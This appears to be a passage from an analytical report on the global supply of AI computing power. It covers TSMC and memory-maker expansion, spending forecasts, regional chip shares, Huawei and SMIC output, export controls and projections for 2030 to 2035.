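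Fabs can be built faster than the table suggests when a company has prepared the site. According to 张, in *台积电法说会*, TSMC announced another 3 nanometre fab in Tainan in October 2026, with production due in the first half of 2028. That's less than two years, presumably because the land and utilities at its existing science park were ready. TSMC's second Arizona fab had been built by January 2026 but won't start volume production until the third quarter of 2027, which shows how long it takes to install and tune the machines.

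Wafer output in 2029 depends on fabs that companies start by about 2027, and output in 2031 depends partly on new sites they choose now. In July 2026, TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, enough for perhaps four more fabs, but set no schedule. Companies can wait until 2028 or 2029 to order most of the packaging lines and data centres for 2030. TSMC's current budget is therefore better evidence about 2030 than its customers' much larger budgets.

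### Why suppliers build less than customers ask

TSMC's capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. It first planned to spend $52 to $56 billion in 2026, then raised the plan in July to $60 to $64 billion, about 50% more than in 2025. In October it raised its sales forecast but left the spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts expect it to spend $75 to $90 billion in 2027, 21 to 45% more than in 2026.

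Wafer capacity will grow more slowly than these budgets. TSMC says the same capacity costs substantially more to build at 2 nanometres than at 3, and will cost even more at the next node. TSMC's budget also depends on its sales. It has kept capital spending at around 30% of revenue for three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, and the 2026 plan comes to about 35%.

Memory makers have been even more cautious. Early in the year, Deloitte reported that industry spending on DRAM capacity would rise just 14% in 2026, to $61 billion, though it thought high prices might push spending higher. ASML plans to make 30% more EUV machines in 2027 and perhaps another 30% more in 2028.

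TSMC and the memory makers are rational to be cautious, because fabs take the longest to build and cost the most to leave idle. If demand falls in 2028, a cloud company can stop ordering chips within months, but TSMC would own half-finished fabs started two years earlier. Building too little costs TSMC less, since its customers have few other suppliers and usually wait. TSMC and the memory makers also went through a glut recently, after the pandemic boom.

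Customers can overstate total demand without lying. Wei argued this on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), saying that every customer tells the truth but "all the truth together is not a truth". Suppose AI companies will need 10 million chips in total, and three of them each expect to serve half the market. They will ask for 15 million chips, and a supplier that made that many would have a third left over.

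TSMC therefore discounts what it hears about demand, and has probably discounted it too much. In January it expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, or about 1.57x a year in dollars. By comparison, the rated power of new chips has recently grown by about 1.8x a year. In July, Wei said the revenue growth figure was now higher but did not give a new one. A cautious forecast like this is partly self-fulfilling, because it leads TSMC to build fewer fabs, which limits how many chips can be sold in 2029.

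### Do longer lead times slow growth?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times would soon slow the growth of computing power. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase would earn, so investors would probably prefer to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns after each step. Epoch AI also estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. A developer can rent $30 million of computing power almost at once, but $30 billion requires new data centres and power plants, and $300 billion requires new fabs.

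It applied this to OpenAI, whose hardware it valued at over $15 billion, growing 2.2x a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected this around 2035. (It called this a trillion-dollar cluster, but meant all of a developer's hardware, wherever it is.)

The calculated delay is smaller unless each tenfold increase has to wait for the previous one. At 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Adding a year to each tenfold increase makes that 3.9 years, or growth of 1.8x a year. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so the total delay is 1.8 years and the date moves to about 2032. If the second increase adds two years instead of one, the date moves to 2033. Only a stronger build-up of delays would move it to 2035. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch AI puts the extra lead time at eight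 months, which would shorten the delay.

So far, companies have started new projects before seeing returns on earlier ones. Google is paying for turbines for 2028 before it knows what its 2026 data centres will earn, and Anthropic's spending commitments far exceed its current revenue. When projects overlap like this, a long but constant lead time means companies must start earlier, but it doesn't reduce growth.

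The evidence on lead times is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, some of the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, even as sites have grown much larger. But Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Hyperion site will take four to five years. The essay was right that the industry would need new fabs, since TSMC's leading-edge lines are now full.

The starting point now looks too low. Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, counting capacity that cloud companies run for them. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, that is $250 to $300 billion of infrastructure each, while Epoch AI's trend would give about $50 billion. At the same price, a trillion dollars would buy 20 gigawatts, which either company would reach around 2029 even at the slower growth rate of 1.8x a year. These capacity figures are forecasts, not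 audited numbers, but even if they are far too high, the date would still fall well before 2035.

### How long spending could keep growing

Spending can't outgrow the world economy forever. If world output is about $120 trillion, the $777 billion that cloud companies spend in 2026 is about 0.65% of it. The table shows how many years their spending would take to reach higher shares, assuming world output grows 5% a year in dollar terms.

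| Growth in spending | Growth in computing power bought | Years to 1% | Years to 2% | Years to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year (recent trend) | 2.2x | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 40% a year | 1.8x | 1.5 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| 23% a year (cash-flow trend) | 1.6x | 2.7 | 7.1 | 12.9 |

If spending keeps growing at its recent rate of 70% a year, it will pass 2% of world output in 2029 and 5% in 2031. A share of 2% may be achievable, since US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had reached 1.4% of GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI. But 5% of world output would be over $7 trillion a year, about ten times the cash the five companies now generate from operations. Unless AI greatly raises revenue and output, spending growth will probably fall below 70% a year before 2030.

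Computing power would keep growing after that, though more slowly. If spending grew only as fast as the world economy and chips kept getting 30% more cost-effective each year, each year's budget would still buy about 1.4x as much computing power as the last.

Analysts expect the slowdown much sooner. In the forecasts Vanguard collected, spending rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion through 2030. That would be less than 1% of world output, so the size of the economy can't explain the plateau. It is unlikely that every company would stop expanding in the same year, and analysts may be reluctant to project growth beyond the companies' guidance.

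### Power and local opposition

A shortage of electricity has clearly caused delays, and it would reduce demand for chips if buyers had no way to power them. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025) named power as a major constraint on new capacity. Deloitte reported that manufacturers had sold out of gas turbines, which data centres use to avoid waiting for the grid, and that permits could become harder to get as households worry about their electricity bills.

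Voters in the United States sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

Neither problem has yet reduced total chip orders by much. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan because other companies delivered computing capacity late, but only from $175 billion to $170 billion. When a local vote blocks a site, the developer can often build elsewhere. TSMC was still turning away orders in 2026, which suggests that its customers did not have large stocks of chips waiting for power.

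Wei's view that wafers are the bottleneck rested partly on assurances from cloud companies, which have an incentive to give them because they want more chips. But TSMC has since sent its own teams to check construction and power at US data centres, and reported in October that the results were good.

The risk is larger for 2028 and later. Patel put new US capacity at about 20 gigawatts in 2026. If annual additions grew 1.8x a year, as fast as the rated power of new chips, the country would have to add 65 gigawatts in 2028 alone. Operators could ease the problem by replacing old chips with more efficient ones at existing sites, but most of the growth would need new power.

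Delays at data centres could also reduce chip supply years later. TSMC inspects these sites to make sure its chips won't sit in storage, and if it found many sites behind schedule, it would have good reason to postpone new fabs. A power shortage in 2027 could therefore lower wafer output in 2030, even if utilities had solved the problem by then.

### The record of market forecasts

In 2024, the research firm Omdia forecast that sales of AI chips for data centres would grow by only 14% a year, from $78 billion in 2024 to $151 billion in 2029, according to UKTIN's *Omdia*. The firm reasoned that the largest models had not grown since January 2021, that developers were turning to smaller and more efficient ones, and that the first rush to adopt AI would end around 2026.

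Omdia's forecast proved too low within about a year. Nvidia alone sold about $104 billion of AI chips in the first nine months of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, its sales for the full year would be about $139 billion, and other companies' chips would bring the total close to Omdia's figure for 2029. Deloitte expects sales of nearly $500 billion in 2026, after first estimating $300 billion. Deloitte may define the market more broadly than Omdia, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Omdia did correctly predict that Google's TPUs would take a larger share of the market.

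Other recent forecasts were also too low, including those that companies made about themselves.

| Forecast | Predicted | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia, 2024 | $151 billion of AI chips in 2029 | nearly $500 billion expected in 2026 |
| Analysts, December 2025 | over $600 billion of capital spending by five cloud companies in 2026 | $557 billion in nine months |
| Wall Street, January 2026 | about $485 billion of AI capital spending in 2026 | about $730 billion by July |
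| Four cloud companies, January 2026 | over $640 billion of capital spending in 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| TSMC, January 2026 | revenue growth of close to 30% in 2026 | about 44% |

The December forecast comes from IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), and the Wall Street figures come from The Next Web (2026). The errors are large for forecasts made less than a year ahead, and all are in the same direction.

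Higher prices account for part of the excess. More expensive memory raises both chip revenue and cloud companies' spending without adding any computing power. Deloitte notes that the whole chip industry's revenue rose 22% in 2025, while shipments of silicon wafers rose only 5.4%. A forecast of wafer shipments or gigawatts could have been more accurate than a forecast in dollars.

All these forecasts also date from a boom, when anyone who expects growth to return to normal will guess too low. When a boom ends, anyone who trusts recent figures will guess too high. Cloud companies' capital spending fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, just as demand for AI chips took off, so even their total budgets were a poor guide to the following year. Omdia's forecasting failure is a good reason to distrust the flat spending that analysts now expect after 2027, but it doesn't rule out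 a slowdown.

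## Chip output and computing power by region

Factories in Taiwan finish nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, and most of those chips go to the United States, so a country's share of production is a poor predictor of its share of use. China is trying to increase its production and use at the same time because US export controls limit what it can buy. Its progress is probably the largest uncertainty in regional forecasts for the 2030s.

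### Who makes the chips

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's wafers on nodes from 5 to 3 nanometres, mostly in Taiwan. The table compares the expansion plans described earlier with China's.

| Region | Main role | Output and dated plans |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Leading-edge logic and advanced packaging | CoWoS capacity to grow 1.9x in 2026 and about 1.5x in 2027; another 3 nanometre fab due in the first half of 2028 |
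| South Korea | HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung | Little new memory capacity before late 2027 or 2028 |
| United States | TSMC's Arizona fabs, Intel's fabs | Second Arizona fab to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027; $100 billion more promised without a schedule |
| Europe | EUV machines | 65 machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and perhaps 110 in 2028, or 1.3x a year |
| China | 7 nanometre-class logic, older generations of HBM | Leading HBM maker to grow about 1.8x a year in 2027 and 2028 |

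Japan, like Europe, matters most for its equipment. A September 2026 Epoch AI study of the Chinese company Huawei lists the tools needed to stack chips. They include machines from Japan's DISCO that thin and cut memory wafers, and machines from the Dutch company Besi and Austria's EV Group that bond dies and wafers together.

The Arizona fabs reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan less than their cost suggests, because their wafers still need advanced packaging, nearly all of which happens in Taiwan. Samsung could be an alternative to TSMC, but Patel said in March 2026 that the only notable AI chip Samsung was about to make was a new Nvidia inference processor. Elon Musk has also arranged for Samsung to make robot chips in Texas, which Patel attributes partly to worries about Taiwan.

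No Western country could replace this supply chain alone. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that the US lead in AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of some equipment and materials. It describes China as the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything itself, though China is still far from doing so in chips.

### Who uses the chips

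About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

Epoch AI bases these shares mainly on customs records. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so shipments to almost any buyer cross a border and leave a trade record. Epoch AI adds China's domestic production, which customs data would not include.

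Chinese and Taiwanese trade records have to be matched carefully because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where they are shipped next. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's records as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's records as an export to Malaysia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Ordinary servers also share a customs code with AI servers, so analysts have to infer from the price which ones contain AI chips.

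The US share is still rising and reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The same article puts China's share at 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

These shares are based on where chips are located, which can differ from who controls them. American cloud companies run data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

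### Regional shares in 2031

The scenario *Europe 2031* forecasts regional shares in gigawatts. The table applies them to its world total of about 370 gigawatts.

| Region | Share in 2031 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 250 |
| China | 15% | about 56 |
| Rest of the world | 11% | about 41 |
| Europe | just over 5% | about 21 |

The European figure has the most evidence behind it. The forecasters listed known and planned AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts and assumed that companies would build most of them. On that basis, they project that Europe's capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21 in 2031, with 37% of it in France. Europe's share of the world total rises from 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls back because the rest of the world builds faster.

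For other countries, the forecast relies on announcements of very large sites. Projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to almost 24 gigawatts, a little over half of the 41 gigawatts the forecast implies. The rest has to come from smaller or unannounced projects. Announced multi-gigawatt sites are also often scaled back or delayed.

The US share is calculated by subtracting the other three shares from the total, so any error in them changes it. China's 15% is an assumption from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. To reach it, Chinese capacity would have to grow about 1.6x a year for six years from roughly 3.5 gigawatts, compared with 1.5x for the world.

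*Europe 2031* also describes a more ambitious European policy that raises Europe's share to 15%. About nine percentage points of this gain come from the United States, and the world total stays the same. Assuming a fixed total is sensible while chip supply is the limit, because a new data centre in France then changes where chips go but not how many chips factories make. If electricity or building sites became the limit instead, new European sites could also raise the world total.

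### Why China's share depends on the unit

China has about 11.5% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, according to *Europe 2031*, which uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners. Chinese chips do less arithmetic per watt. The two shares imply that each H100-equivalent in China takes about 2.5 times as much power as one elsewhere:

(11.5 ÷ 5) ÷ (88.5 ÷ 95) = 2.5

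The 5% also looks inconsistent with the 10% from customs records. Smuggling may explain part of the difference, since owners rarely declare smuggled chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. That is 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide, in line with the customs estimate. Without the smuggled chips, China's share would be about 7%.

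China's share is much larger if ordinary data centres are included. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's total data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, about 22% of the world total, compared with 56 in the United States and about 31 elsewhere. China can evidently build and power data centres, so its small share of AI computing power mostly reflects a shortage of good chips.

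### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a smaller example of the same problem. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's computing power from satellite images.

The cooling units on each building were counted and measured to estimate its IT power, because cooling equipment has to remove nearly all the heat that servers produce. One group of buildings had too little cooling for modern AI servers and was excluded. The other four groups had enough for 286 megawatts of IT power. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred, coloured fan blades suggested that three of the four were running.

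Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei filled the buildings with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. This gives roughly 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The interval alone gives a range of 3 to 12%.

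Only two of the other Chinese sites Cottier and Bye examined probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. They could have missed a larger site, but it would have to be many times larger than Horinger to change the comparison with Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the IT power of the three running buildings at 170 megawatts, after allowing for empty racks. They provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site provides about 640, even though it uses Amazon's own fairly weak chips. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle.

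The next building at Horinger, due in early 2028, will lower the site's computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI expects it to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt. That would increase the site's power capacity by over 60% but its computing power by about 36%, so a forecast in gigawatts would overstate the growth in computing power.

Larger sites are planned. TechNode (2026) reported that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that could eventually draw around a gigawatt. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the installation would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as Horinger today. It would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

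### SMIC's process and yields

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of their processors. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it relies on DUV multi-patterning.

N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC's 3-nanometre process, used for Nvidia's Rubin, fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should raise its transistor density by only 20%, while TSMC plans a 1.6-nanometre-class process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre-class one in 2029. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold density advantage through 2030.

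Yield is the other difficulty. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that SMIC's yields were poor and that only a small part of its capacity went to Ascend chips, because smaller phone processors were better business. Defects spoil large dies much more often than small ones. If they fall at random on the wafer, the share of working dies is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives an illustration in which 70% of Huawei's phone processors work. Each of these dies measures 137 mm², so the process would have about 0.0026 defects per mm². At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

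This helps to explain the design of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip of 2026. It has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C has two of about 665 mm². With the defect rate in the example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, and each wafer would also hold more of them. SMIC's real yields may be quite different, but smaller dies would still have an advantage. However, a chip with less silicon does less arithmetic.

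### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and about 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026, and Huawei reportedly does too.

Huawei's output has grown more slowly in computing power than in number of chips. Its 2025 output included 653,000 units of the 910C, which alone equal about 500,000 H100s, and Epoch AI puts its 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. Total computing power has therefore grown less than 1.8x, compared with 1.9x for the number of chips and well below the world's recent 2.5x. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

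How much of its output Huawei can repeat depends on where the memory came from. The table uses Epoch AI's chip counts, with computing power rounded.

| Chips made in 2026 | Source of memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
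| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before the United States banned the sales. Over 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory, most of it from this stockpile. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share that year.

Huawei has adapted to its shortage of HBM by making different chips for different stages of inference. The 950PR handles the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory speed. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

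### The shortage of Chinese HBM

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun to make HBM in volume. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast of its capacity.

| End of year | CXMT's HBM capacity (wafers per month) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 6.0x |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 1.8x |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 1.8x |

Even with this growth, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied entirely on Chinese HBM. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million that year. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% by then, because rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba will want more.

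Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable memory and the computing power that each company pairs with it:

gap in 2026 = 73 (memory) × 2.7 (computing power per gigabyte) = about 200

gap in 2028 = 11 (memory) × 9 (computing power per gigabyte) = about 100

China should therefore make rapid progress on memory while its processors fall further behind. Tracking only HBM wafers would greatly overstate how fast China is catching up. The estimate for 2028 depends partly on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose memory Nvidia may cut because of the worldwide shortage.

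Huawei looks stronger for work limited by memory speed. Measured in memory bandwidth, its output of chips with Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, so the shortage is less severe for running models than for training them.

Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to Huawei in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei could also build more chips with ordinary memory, like the 950PR. Epoch AI's estimate of 1% leaves these out, so it is better read as a lower bound on Huawei's total output than as a prediction.

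### Huawei's roadmap to 2030

Huawei plans to roughly double performance with each of its next two generations, the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's process will barely improve over that time, so Huawei will have to fit more or larger dies into each package. The 970 would come close to the performance of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei showed an accelerated roadmap in September 2026, but gaining a few months would not close a gap of about four years.

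Huawei also connects more chips together, up to 8,192 in its newest system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The larger system can make up for weak chips if software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, since distant ones have to share slower links. Huawei's software is still a weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from the company's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia's.

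From 2030, Huawei wants to stack logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding. By 2031, it aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nanometre process using dies from a 5 nanometre-class process. Huawei has begun with small phone chips, which run cooler and have better yields. In Epoch AI's yield example, about half of the two-die stacks of phone processors would work, compared with about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies. Huawei will need far higher yields to stack dies that large. Nvidia plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

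China can still buy many of the bonding machines this requires. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months of that year. But US controls cover several tools that Huawei would need for better yields or for three or more layers.

### Domestic lithography machines

All of China's 7 and 14 nanometre production uses ASML's DUV machines, according to Patel. Chinese machine makers still buy some lenses and stages from Japan, but Patel expects China to make DUV machines entirely from domestic parts by 2030. Patel suggests it might make 100 a year, but calls that number "a shot in the dark". ASML already makes hundreds a year.

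Chinese EUV machines will take longer, and Epoch AI does not expect them until after 2030. Even if China has working machines by 2030, as Patel expects, it would not have large numbers until about 2035 to 2037 if it increased production as slowly as ASML did. China could move faster because it knows the technology works and can study ASML's approach. Even so, domestic EUV is unlikely to affect AI chip output much in the early 2030s.

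### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

Early in 2026, Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The table compares this forecast with later evidence and counts a B300 as 2.5 H100s, which makes the central estimate about 800,000 H100s.

| Source | Forecast for 2026 (B300-equivalents) | Later evidence |
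|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 | about 190,000 (60%) | about 16,000 by November |
| Ascend chips made in China | about 80,000 (25%) | about 350,000 for all Ascend chips |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad illegally | about 50,000 (15%) | No firm figure |

The forecast was wrong about the main source. The United States allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, but only about 40,000 of the chips had arrived by November 2026 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). The forecast also overstated how much a shortage of HBM would hold back Huawei. Epoch AI's higher figure includes chips with slower memory and others made from foreign stockpiles. The two errors roughly cancel, and China's total for 2026 is probably within Grunewald's range.

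Smuggling is hard to measure, but trade records leave little doubt that it is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues say their data show over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. If that figure includes the power used by whole sites, it would correspond to roughly a million H100s, above Epoch AI's median estimate but within its range.

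Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these chips. Renting them has generally been legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is Chinese. China had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and could have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by ServerNews. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to China. Chinese developers therefore have noticeably more computing power than the country's 10% share suggests.

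### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The United States moved to restrict this renting on November 19, 2026. A new rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The effects appeared within two weeks. Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation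 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The rule should have little effect on world output in the next few years, because other customers will buy almost any chip that Chinese tenants can't use. It will probably raise the US share and lower Southeast Asia's. It also gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, which could bring SMIC and CXMT more investment and help Huawei improve its software. These benefits would take years, but Chinese developers could lose their rented chips within months.

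### Could China overtake after 2030?

The case that China could overtake the United States depends mainly on AI taking a long time to pay off. Patel argues that US companies are building on the assumption of very high returns. If the returns disappoint, Western investment would slow while China continued to build a complete supply chain with state backing and a large pool of engineers, giving it a chance to pass the United States by the mid-2030s. If AI revenue keeps multiplying, the returns will pay for more American chips and the gap will widen.

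China also has an advantage in electricity. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) describe China's enormous build-out of power plants as a way to narrow the gap with the US. Rhodium Group considers energy the main constraint on data centres outside China. But a US power shortage would not by itself give China more chips. As long as export controls hold, Nvidia would more likely send surplus chips to the Gulf, India or Europe.

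Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output based on Chinese HBM will grow about 2.9x a year from 2026 to 2028, while Nvidia's output grows about 2.1x a year. This would narrow Nvidia's lead from 200-fold to 100-fold. If the lead kept halving every two years, Huawei would not catch up until about 2041.

Epoch AI also considers a 2030 scenario much more favourable to China, in which the country has 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. If Nvidia's output grows 1.6x a year after 2028, in line with Patel's path for EUV machines, it would reach about 256 million in 2030, or 17 times the middle of Huawei's range. The next table shows how fast Huawei's output of computing power would have to grow in this scenario.

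| Nvidia's growth after 2030 | Huawei's growth to match it by 2035 | Huawei's growth to match it by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x a year | 2.8x a year | 2.1x a year |
| 1.2x a year | 2.1x a year | 1.6x a year |
| None | 1.8x a year | 1.3x a year |

Huawei could not sustain growth of 2.1x a year for ten years just by building more of the same fabs, although the world has recently managed 2.5x a year. If computing power per wafer improved 1.35x a year, which is optimistic for a company without EUV, physical output would have to grow almost 1.6x a year. After ten years it would be about 90 times as high, and HBM alone would need far more wafers than the 2 million a month in the scenario.

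If Nvidia's growth slowed to 1.2x a year, Huawei would need physical growth of about 1.2x a year to catch up by 2040, which is far more plausible than the rate it would need without a slowdown. Whether China overtakes the West before 2040 may therefore depend more on a Western slowdown than on anything China does, unless China masters EUV or LogicFolding unusually quickly.

The Council on Foreign Relations, in arguing for strict export controls, claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated. Huawei made at least 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, and a hundred times that would be at least 50 million, probably close to Nvidia's output in 2027. The council's broader conclusion is still sound, because Huawei has no prospect of growing a hundredfold in two years.

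China could match the United States in installed computing power more easily than Huawei could match Nvidia, because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. The customs data suggest that the United States has about seven times as much as China. To catch up by the end of 2035, China would need an annual growth factor about 1.25 times that of the United States. For example, if the US total grew 1.6x a year, China's would have to grow 2.0x. The US share is currently rising, so China would first have to reverse that trend.

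### What losing Taiwan would do to world output

A war or blockade around Taiwan would reduce world chip output far more than any export rule would. Patel estimates that without Taiwan, Intel and Samsung could supply perhaps 10 to 20 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year by the end of the decade, instead of hundreds. That is at least 90% below the 200-gigawatt ceiling set by EUV machines.

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, existing data centres would keep running. If the world had 300 gigawatts of AI capacity at that point, new chips would add only 3 to 7% a year, and retirements would offset some of that. South Korea would have plenty of HBM but too few processors to use it.

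Recovery would take years. Even if TSMC's engineers escaped, they would have to rebuild its fabs and packaging plants in places like Arizona. ASML could also struggle to supply replacement lithography machines because they contain Taiwanese chips, though mostly not the most advanced ones.

It is less clear how China would compare afterwards. Patel thinks it would have the most complete chip supply chain in the world. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, based on how chips flow through each economy. Both could be right, because Epoch AI's measure covers products of all kinds and Patel mainly discusses the ability to make chips.

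For AI chips alone, the two sides could end up close. Sites totalling 10 to 20 gigawatts would hold 9 to 19 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Nvidia's late-2025 chips. In Epoch AI's favourable scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Better Western designs would probably raise the first figure severalfold by 2030, while a blockade or new sanctions could cut off the foreign tools that Huawei's projected output depends on.

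## Projections of AI computing power for 2030 to 2035

Two forecasts by the AI Futures Project, which studies the chip supply chain and produced *AI 2027*, put the world's AI hardware at 300 and 435 gigawatts in 2030, ten to fifteen times its level at the start of 2026. The higher forecast is from 2025. The group had lowered it to 300 gigawatts by May 2026, according to a draft of *Europe 2031* from that month. *Europe 2031* extends the lower forecast by a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects growth rates instead.

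| Forecast | Published | Projection | What it measures | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 435 GW in 2030 | Stock, in power | 1.7x |
| AI Futures Project | By May 2026 | 300 GW in 2030 | Stock, in power | 1.6x |
| *Europe 2031* | June 2026 | 373 GW in 2031 | Stock, in power | 1.5x on average, 1.25x in 2031 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 64 times the 2025 level in 2030 | Stock, in computing power | 2.3x |
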